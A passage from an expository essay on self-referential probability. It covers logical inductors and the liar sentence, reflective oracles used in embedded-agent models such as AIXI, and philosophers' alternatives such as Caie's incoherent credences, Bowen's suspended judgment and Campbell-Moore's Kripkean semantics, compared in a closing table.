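For example, let the bounds be 0.2 and 0.4 and let δₙ be 1/n, so that the margin on day 1,000 is 0.001. If the price of φₙ is between 0.201 and 0.399, the inductor gives the true statement "the price is between 0.2 and 0.4" a probability above 1 − εₙ. If the price is 0.199 or less, or 0.401 or more, the inductor gives the statement a probability below εₙ. If the price is within 0.001 of either bound, the theorem guarantees nothing.

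These margins serve the same purpose as open intervals. Open-interval reflection leaves a comparison between ℙ(φ) and a number q unsettled only when the two are exactly equal. On day n, a logical inductor can leave the comparison unsettled when they differ by no more than δₙ, and this range shrinks towards q as n grows. One can choose the margins δₙ in advance, but not the errors εₙ. The theorem guarantees only that the errors shrink to 0, which may take a very long time.

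For a rational p strictly between 0 and 1, let Gₙ be the liar sentence for day n, which is true if and only if ℙₙ(Gₙ) < p. If the margins were 0, Gₙ would rule out every value of ℙₙ(Gₙ) once the errors were small enough, just as the liar sentence rules out every probability under exact reflection.

Instead, ℙₙ(Gₙ) tends to p. Suppose the price were below p − 0.01 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on such a day, wait until T had proved Gₙ, and then buy another. Each share would pay $1, because a price below p makes Gₙ true, so the trader would gain more than 1 − p each time and exploit the market. Similarly, a trader could profit by selling if the price were above p + 0.01 on infinitely many days. The same reasoning applies to any other margin, so the price must approach p.

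### How the price stays near p without becoming predictable

On each day the price of Gₙ is a definite rational number, and it is either below p or not. When p is 0.3, if efficient traders could tell that the price would be just below 0.3 on even-numbered days, they would buy on those days at about 30 cents and receive $1, which would push the price up and destroy the pattern. If the price seemed to be below 0.3 on half of all days, with no further pattern, traders could still profit by buying every day, because each share would cost about 30 cents and pay 50 cents on average. Trading stops being profitable only when the price looks 30% likely to be below 0.3.

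The reflective distribution divides its worlds in the same proportions for the 30% sentence, with infinitesimal differences from 0.3. In *Logical Induction*, days take the place of worlds, and the differences are ordinary numbers that shrink from day to day. The match isn't perfect, because the share of days on which Gₙ is true doesn't have to settle at 0.3. *Logical Induction* proves only that this share keeps returning to values as close to 0.3 as one likes.

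Someone with enough time could compute the price and check whether it was below 0.3. An efficient trader can't do this in advance, but it receives the day's price when its order goes through. If it could respond to the exact price, it could always make money on Gₙ by buying one share whenever the price was below 0.3 and selling one otherwise. It would gain more than 70 cents when it bought and at least 30 cents when it sold. No sequence of prices could then satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

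The definition therefore requires each trader's order to depend continuously on the prices. A trader might buy one share at 0.29, buy less as the price rises, trade nothing at 0.30, and then sell gradually more, reaching one share at 0.31. A small enough change in price hardly changes the order, so in effect traders can respond to prices with only limited precision.

Continuity also makes the prices computable. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices that stay the same when it adds the size of the trader's order to each one and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Such prices exist by Brouwer's theorem. At these prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. Only finitely many sentences are for sale on a given day, so a program can try one set of rational prices after another until it finds one close enough to the fixed point to limit the trader's gain on day n to $2⁻ⁿ.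 The trader's gains over all days then add up to at most $1.

To extend this from one trader to every efficient trader, the algorithm gives each a budget and combines their orders into those of one large trader, which exploits the market if any of them does.

The draft's proof had no such shortcut, because it has to find probabilities for infinitely many sentences at once and its rule permits a range of responses at the threshold. *Logical Induction* mentions a variant closer to the draft, in which a trader may specify a range of acceptable trades at a given price instead of a single order.

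### Whether the limit knows itself

ℙ∞ is the limit of a computable sequence, so arithmetic can define it, but ℙ∞ does not satisfy open-interval reflection about its own definition. If it did, it would give probability 1 to every true statement that its probability for φ lies strictly between two rational numbers. *Logical Induction* proves that ℙ∞ gives probability 1 only to theorems of T, so all these statements would be theorems. By the closed converse of open-interval reflection, any theorem of this form would give correct bounds, at least if the endpoints are included. A program could therefore find ℙ∞(φ) to any precision by searching for proofs, but no program can compute ℙ∞.

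The argument applies to every distribution that is coherent over such a theory and satisfies open-interval reflection about its own definition. If a program can list the theory's axioms, the distribution must be certain of something that the theory can't prove. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat's distribution is certain that T is inconsistent. A logical inductor avoids such unsupported certainties, but its accurate beliefs are about the prices on particular days, not their limit.

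### Reflective oracles

The reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues answer questions about programs instead of sentences. They may answer at random only when a program's output probability exactly equals the threshold in the question.

If a program queries the oracle on whether the program will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns 0 after a yes and 1 after a no, the oracle must answer yes half the time. Any other mixture of answers would move the program's probability of returning 1 away from 0.5. The oracle would then have to give a definite answer, which the program's output would make wrong.

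A program can use the oracle to find another program's probability to any precision. It queries the oracle at 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. A "yes" at p shows only that the probability is at least p, and a "no" shows only that it is at most p. The program therefore gets closed bounds that are always correct, but it can never establish that the probability is exactly p. A reflective distribution's beliefs are just as reliable if one reads each of its strict bounds as a closed one.

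Fallenstein and colleagues also extend the definition to programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any threshold below 0.3 and no for any threshold above 0.5, but it may answer either way for thresholds in between.

No ordinary program can compute the oracle, for the same reason that no program can compute a coherent distribution. A program can search for a proof of φ or of its negation, returning 1 if it proves φ and 0 if it proves the negation. When asked about this program with a threshold of 1/2, the oracle must answer yes if φ is provable and no if φ is refutable, as S did. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and recent work depends on this.

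Much of that work concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment but isn't computable itself, so none of them can contain another AIXI. With a reflective oracle, the agent and its environments can all be programs that use the same oracle. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rates this approach as excellent and perhaps underappreciated, because a limit-computable oracle gives the agent a randomised algorithm that can be stopped at any time. The paper's main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

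*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, uses reflective oracles to solve an older problem in game theory. Players who start with beliefs about each other and update them are sure to learn to predict one another only if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others really do. This is hard to arrange because a player that considers many strategies is usually more complicated than any of them. The paper uses the class of strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can compute, which is large enough to include the players themselves. In repeated games with known rules, the players' behaviour converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper also constructs an agent that predicts its own actions and has consistent beliefs about its own policy. All of the paper's results are limit-computable.

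*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a related oracle for prediction. The paper's agents assign probabilities to a class of possible universes, some of which contain agents that use the oracle to predict with the same mixture of universes. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every universal prior, meaning one that gives some weight to every universe in the class, as long as a program can approximate the weights from below.

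## Other premises that could be given up instead

The contradiction follows from five premises, and several philosophers would rather keep exact self-knowledge and weaken one of the other four. They write about a person's degrees of belief, or credences, but the derivation is the same as for a distribution over sentences. Let G be the liar sentence with threshold 1/2, so that G is true if and only if your credence in G is below 1/2.

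### Incoherent credences

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie gives up the probability axioms. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, reconstructs his argument, which needs surprisingly little self-knowledge. Caie's rational agent, Hiro, doesn't have to be certain of anything about his credence in G. He only has to be more confident than not about which side of 1/2 it is on:

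1. If his credence in G is at least 1/2, then his credence that it is at least 1/2 is above 1/2.
2. If his credence in G is below 1/2, then his credence that it is below 1/2 is above 1/2.

Suppose Hiro's credence in G is below 1/2. By the second rule, his credence that it is below 1/2 is above 1/2. G is the claim that this credence is below 1/2, so his credence in G is above 1/2, which contradicts the assumption. His credence in G must therefore be at least 1/2. By the first rule, his credence in "not G" is then above 1/2, and the two credences add up to more than 1.

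So Hiro can't be both coherent and this aware of his own mind. If rationality required coherence, it would also require him to have poor access to his own beliefs, which Caie finds implausible. The reflective distribution has this defect, but only barely. It gives G probability 1/2, so the claim that G's probability is at least 1/2 is true. Caie's first rule requires the distribution to give that claim a probability above 1/2, but it gives it exactly 1/2.

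Caie also turns against the probability axioms a standard defence of them, which says that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth however the world turns out. But Hiro's credence in G affects whether G is true. Suppose inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances of each credence from 1 (for a truth) or 0 (for a falsehood). If Hiro gives G credence 1/2, then G is false, and he can give "not G" credence 1. His total inaccuracy is 0.25, the lowest possible. The best coherent choice is 1/2 for both sentences, with a total of 0.5.

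Caie gave up coherence to protect introspection. But according to the abstract on PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore argues in a 2015 reply that introspection fails because of Caie's accuracy criterion, not because of coherence. She also shows in her thesis that the criterion can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and even negative credences.

As an example of the first result, if Hiro's credence in G is 1/2, then G is false, so the most accurate credence in the equivalent sentence "G and G" is 0. For the second result, take a sentence that is true exactly when its credence is from 0 to 1/2. Any credence from 0 to 1 differs from the truth value by at least 1/2, but a credence of −0.01 makes the sentence false and differs by only 0.01.

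Betting doesn't settle the dispute in favour of coherence. With credences of 1/2 in G and 1 in "not G", Hiro would pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if G is true, and $1 for a bet that pays $1 if G is false. Only one can pay, so if he buys both he is sure to lose 50 cents. But a bookmaker who knows Hiro's credence in G can make him lose money whatever that credence is. If it is at least 1/2, G is false, and the bookmaker sells him a bet on G. If it is below 1/2, G is true, and the bookmaker buys one from him. An agent with the reflective distribution would lose 50 cents in the same way. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent shouldn't use credences of this kind to set betting prices. She also proposes that agents judge the accuracy of alternative credences from the standpoint of the credences they already have.

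An example from Hilary Greaves, which Bowen also discusses, gives another reason to distrust the accuracy argument. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, all ten come out. Her expected inaccuracy is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 if she believes what she sees, but only 1 if she denies it. Konek and Levinstein respond by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence, which has effects, from the resulting state, which should fit the world. If they are right, the credences Caie found are the most accurate ones for Hiro to adopt, but not necessarily the ones his evidence supports.

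### A mind reader who sets the chances

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber studies the general case in which your credence in a proposition affects whether it is true. A mind reader measures your credence c in a proposition A at some moment and then sets the chance of A to f(c), where f is a function you know. If you also know c exactly and accept David Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly that your credence should equal the chance when you know the chance, then c must equal f(c).

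If f is continuous, some credence meets this condition, because the graph of f must meet the diagonal. In Greaves's original version of the promotion story, the chance that Alice gets promoted is 1 − c, so the matching credence is 1/2. Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to elections in 1954. A published forecast may change how people vote, but if its effect is continuous, some forecast will still come true.

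A function with a jump may have no matching credence. Suppose the mind reader sets the chance to 0.9 if your credence is at most 1/2, and to 0.1 otherwise. Only 0.9 or 0.1 could match, but a credence of 0.9 produces a chance of 0.1, and a credence of 0.1 produces a chance of 0.9. The liar is a more extreme case, with chances of 1 and 0.

Settling for the credence closest to its own chance may not be possible, because Reaber points out that there may be no closest one. If f(0) = 1/2 and f(c) = c/2 for every other c, the gap can be as small as you like but never 0, so every choice can be improved. He also considers it irrational for your credence to differ at all from a chance you know. Following open-interval reflection doesn't mean accepting this kind of near miss, because the distribution gives G probability exactly 1/2 and leaves uncertain which side of the threshold that probability is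 on.

Another option is to give up the assumption that credences can be measured exactly. A mind reader who can't reliably tell 0.5 from 0.50001 can't make the chance jump between them, so f is continuous and a matching credence exists. This may well solve the problem for actual mind readers, but it doesn't solve it for the arithmetical liar, whose truth depends on the exact probability without anyone measuring it.

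Reaber's remaining suggestion is close to the draft's solution. If your introspection is imperfect, your credence only has to equal the expected chance. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, you could have credence 1/2 in A and also credence 1/2 that your credence in A is at most 1/2. The expected chance is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals your credence in A. If the chance instead dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 at a credence of 0.3, you would need credence 0.3 in A and credence 1/4 that your credence in A is at most 0.3, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

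Reaber doubts that this helps much, because you can't control how your introspection goes wrong, so you can't count on the errors having the right proportions. The draft's fixed-point theorem partly addresses this doubt by showing that some distribution has the right proportions for every sentence at once, but it doesn't show how a person could acquire such beliefs.

Time causes a further problem for people. In what Reaber calls A Guessing Game, someone asks you whether your credence at an earlier moment was more likely to have been at most 1/2 or above it. She sets the chance of A to about 0.9 if you give the first answer and 0.1 if you give the second. A credence near 1/2 may be reasonable beforehand, but once you hear your own answer, your credence has to swing to 0.9 or 0.1. For a fixed distribution, the nearest equivalent is a sentence S with

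S ↔ P('P('S') ≤ 1/2') > 1/2.

Open-interval reflection assigns probability 1/2 to both S and the claim that P('S') ≤ 1/2, by the same reasoning as for the liar. These values never need revising, because the distribution is never updated on the answer.

### Suspending judgment

Bowen agrees with Caie that a rational agent should be able to know her own attitudes, but she thinks he gives up too much coherence. She proposes that the agent suspend judgment on G.

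Suspending judgment is more than lacking an opinion. In one of Bowen's examples, Alice has no opinion on whether aliens exist because she has never thought about it, while Nathan suspends judgment because he has thought about it and decided that the evidence is insufficient. Bowen proposes that an agent should also suspend judgment when every other attitude would violate some norm of rationality. The liar seems to be such a case, since whatever precise credence you adopt, you can work out that you ought to have a different one.

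Suspending judgment on G differs from having a credence of 1/2 in it. Someone with that credence should be willing to buy or sell, for 50p, a bet that pays £1 if G is true, which is a definite commitment. Bowen represents suspension by a set of credences. On her reading, the set as a whole describes a definite state of mind in which some comparisons are missing. For example, you might be neither more nor less confident of G than of a fair coin landing heads, and not equally confident either. Someone who suspends judgment on G should also suspend judgment on "not G", but should still believe "G or not G".

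Whether this avoids the paradox depends on what G implies about a person who has no single credence. If suspending judgment counts as not having a credence below 1/2, then G is false, and anyone who knows that she has suspended judgment can work this out. Caie's sentence, that Hiro's credence *isn't at least* 1/2, has the opposite problem, because it seems to be true if Hiro has no credence at all.

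Reaber makes a similar objection to imprecise credences in the mind-reader case. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains the chance that the mind reader sets. But if you know how she responds to that interval, you know the exact chance, and it is odd to remain completely noncommittal about a proposition whose chance you know.

Bowen accepts that her solution faces a new liar sentence, such as "I either suspend judgment on this sentence or have a credence below 1/2 in it", which is true if the agent suspends judgment on it. For sentences of this kind, she proposes that it should be indeterminate which set of credences the agent has. A further sentence can then mention that indeterminacy, and she responds with indeterminacy at the next level. This series has no end, so, unlike the draft's theorem, her solution never covers all self-referential sentences at once.

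Campbell-Moore makes a related proposal in a 2021 paper (listed on PhilPeople). She allows credences to be indeterminate and requires them to follow the evidence, which may also be indeterminate. For G, the candidates could be just 0 and 1. A credence of 0 makes G true and so supports 1, and a credence of 1 makes G false and so supports 0. The evidence therefore supports the same two candidates the agent started with, so the pair is stable although neither candidate is stable alone. She shows that principles of this kind can always be satisfied. The drawback is that rational people must sometimes have indeterminate credences.

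### Leaving the liar unsettled

*How to express self-referential probability* develops a different theory without sharp values, based on Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Campbell-Moore starts with a collection of possible worlds, each of which distributes weight over all of them in its own way. At first no sentence has a truth value. Sentences that don't mention truth or probability get theirs from the facts of each world. Each later round then assigns truth values to sentences about those that already have them.

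Suppose three worlds have weight 1/3 each, and a sentence ψ is settled as true in the first, as false in the second, and unsettled in the third. The claim that ψ has probability at least 0.3 is already true, because the first world alone has weight 1/3. The claim that it has probability at least 0.7 is already false, because the first and third worlds together have weight only 2/3. The claim that it has probability at least 0.5 stays unsettled until ψ is settled in the third world.

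Later rounds never reverse a verdict, and eventually they add no new ones. In the simplest such construction, G never gets a verdict in any world. To settle G, we would first have to settle whether its probability is at least 1/2, and we could do that only if G were already settled in some world. The semantics therefore places G's probability only somewhere in the range from 0 to 1.

A final step turns the verdicts into an ordinary classical interpretation of the language, in which a sentence counts as true only if it was settled as true. Neither G nor "not G" counts as true. Introspection then has two halves:

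1. If it is true that P('φ') ≥ a, then "P('φ') ≥ a" has probability 1.
2. If it is true that P('φ') is not at least a, then "P('φ') is not at least a" has probability 1.

Both halves hold as long as each world gives weight 1 to worlds that share its own weights. The second half depends on the truth predicate, expressed by the words "it is true that". In the final interpretation, the probability of G isn't at least 1/2, because nothing settled that it was. Without the truth predicate, the second half would require certainty that the probability isn't at least 1/2, which the semantics doesn't provide. Including the predicate avoids this problem because the condition then isn't met, so the principle requires nothing.

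Campbell-Moore has a reason for this besides avoiding the paradox. Following Johannes Stern, she thinks that we should use the truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name, rather than relying on principles about probability alone.

The semantics also keeps the ordinary whole numbers. If the weights are countably additive, it satisfies a version of N-additivity for ranges, a condition that every reflective distribution violates badly. But it gives up part of coherence. A sentence "A or B" gets the verdict true only when A or B does, so the logical truth "G or not G" remains unsettled. The lower end of its range is 0, and the upper end of the range for the contradiction "G and not G" is 1. Sentences that don't depend on paradoxical ones keep sharp probabilities.

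Campbell-Moore's thesis develops two alternatives. One uses supervaluation, a more generous rule for verdicts that settles a sentence if it is true on every admissible way of settling the rest. "G or not G" then has probability 1, and the theory is closely related to imprecise credences. The other keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but replaces a single interpretation with an endless sequence of revisions.

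In one version of the revision theory, a sentence's probability depends on how often it was true at earlier stages. The liar with threshold 0.3 is true whenever its past frequency is below 0.3 and false otherwise. It starts out true, is false for the next three stages, and is true again at the fifth, when its frequency has fallen to 1/4. Over the finite stages, the frequency approaches 0.3, the value that open-interval reflection also gives. It is hard to say which stage, if any, is the correct interpretation.

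### Changing the logic

The derivation assumes that your credence in G is either below 1/2 or not. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, explores what happens if classical logic fails for such claims. The principles of rational credence that conflict over the liar can then all be true.

He argues that anyone who already rejects classical logic because of the ordinary liar should also reject it for claims about people's beliefs. He recommends that if it is neither right to assert nor right to deny that the liar is true, the same should hold of the claim that you believe it. He argues that the more usual advice for non-classical logicians, to take a definite attitude toward the liar, brings back the paradoxes of belief.

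This has some appeal as an account of people, whose states of mind may be unsettled in many ways. Caie acknowledges that it may not fit some theories of belief, particularly those that treat each belief as a separate psychological state with its own content. It doesn't fit ℙ, because the probability ℙ assigns to G is either below 1/2 or not.

### Introspection as an axiom

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* derives a contradiction from the axiom "what has probability 1 is certain to have probability 1". The derivation also assumes that Necessitation, the rule that whatever the theory proves has probability 1, applies to consequences of that axiom. In the 2013 draft, the rule doesn't apply to them, because T contains no introspection principle.

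One could instead keep introspection as an axiom and drop Necessitation. This has a precedent in theories of truth. The rule that lets you infer "A is true" from a proof of A is inconsistent with the axiom "if A is true, then A", so some theories drop the rule and others drop the axiom. For probability, the paper keeps Necessitation, since something can have probability 1 and still be false. It leaves open what a reasonable theory without Necessitation would look like.

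The paper also has a result that counts against the draft's solution. Adding N-additivity to the paper's basic theory leaves it consistent but makes it ω-inconsistent, which the paper considers almost as bad as an outright contradiction. The certainties of a reflective distribution are ω-inconsistent too. Without N-additivity, the basic theory is true of the ordinary numbers but allows very little introspection.

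### Comparing the costs

| What gives way | Logic | Coherence | Attitude to G | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | classical | lost | credence 1/2, with 1 in "not G" | usually confident and correct |
| Sharp values, through suspension | classical | weakened | suspended judgment | full, where attitudes are determinate |
| Sharp values, through Kripke's method | classical outside the truth predicate | fails for "G or not G" | a range from 0 to 1 | full, for claims that count as true |
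| Classical logic | non-classical for claims about credences | kept | as unsettled as G itself | kept |
| Exactness | classical | kept | probability 1/2 | to within any margin |

Of these options, only open-interval reflection keeps classical logic, full coherence and a sharp value for every sentence. It also gives up little self-knowledge, since the distribution can be unsure how a probability compares with a number only when the two are equal. It is the natural choice for someone who wants to keep calculating with probabilities in the usual way.

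A less obvious drawback of open-interval reflection is that the distribution misdescribes itself at that number, sometimes with certainty, and needs infinitesimals to do so. Kripke's method avoids both problems, and someone who mainly wants a theory that is true of the ordinary whole numbers has good reason to prefer it. But a range from 0 to 1 is hardly more informative than "undefined", which the draft introduced probabilities to improve on. It doesn't distinguish the liar with threshold 0.01 from the liar with threshold 0.99, whereas open-interval reflection gives them probabilities of 1% and 99%.
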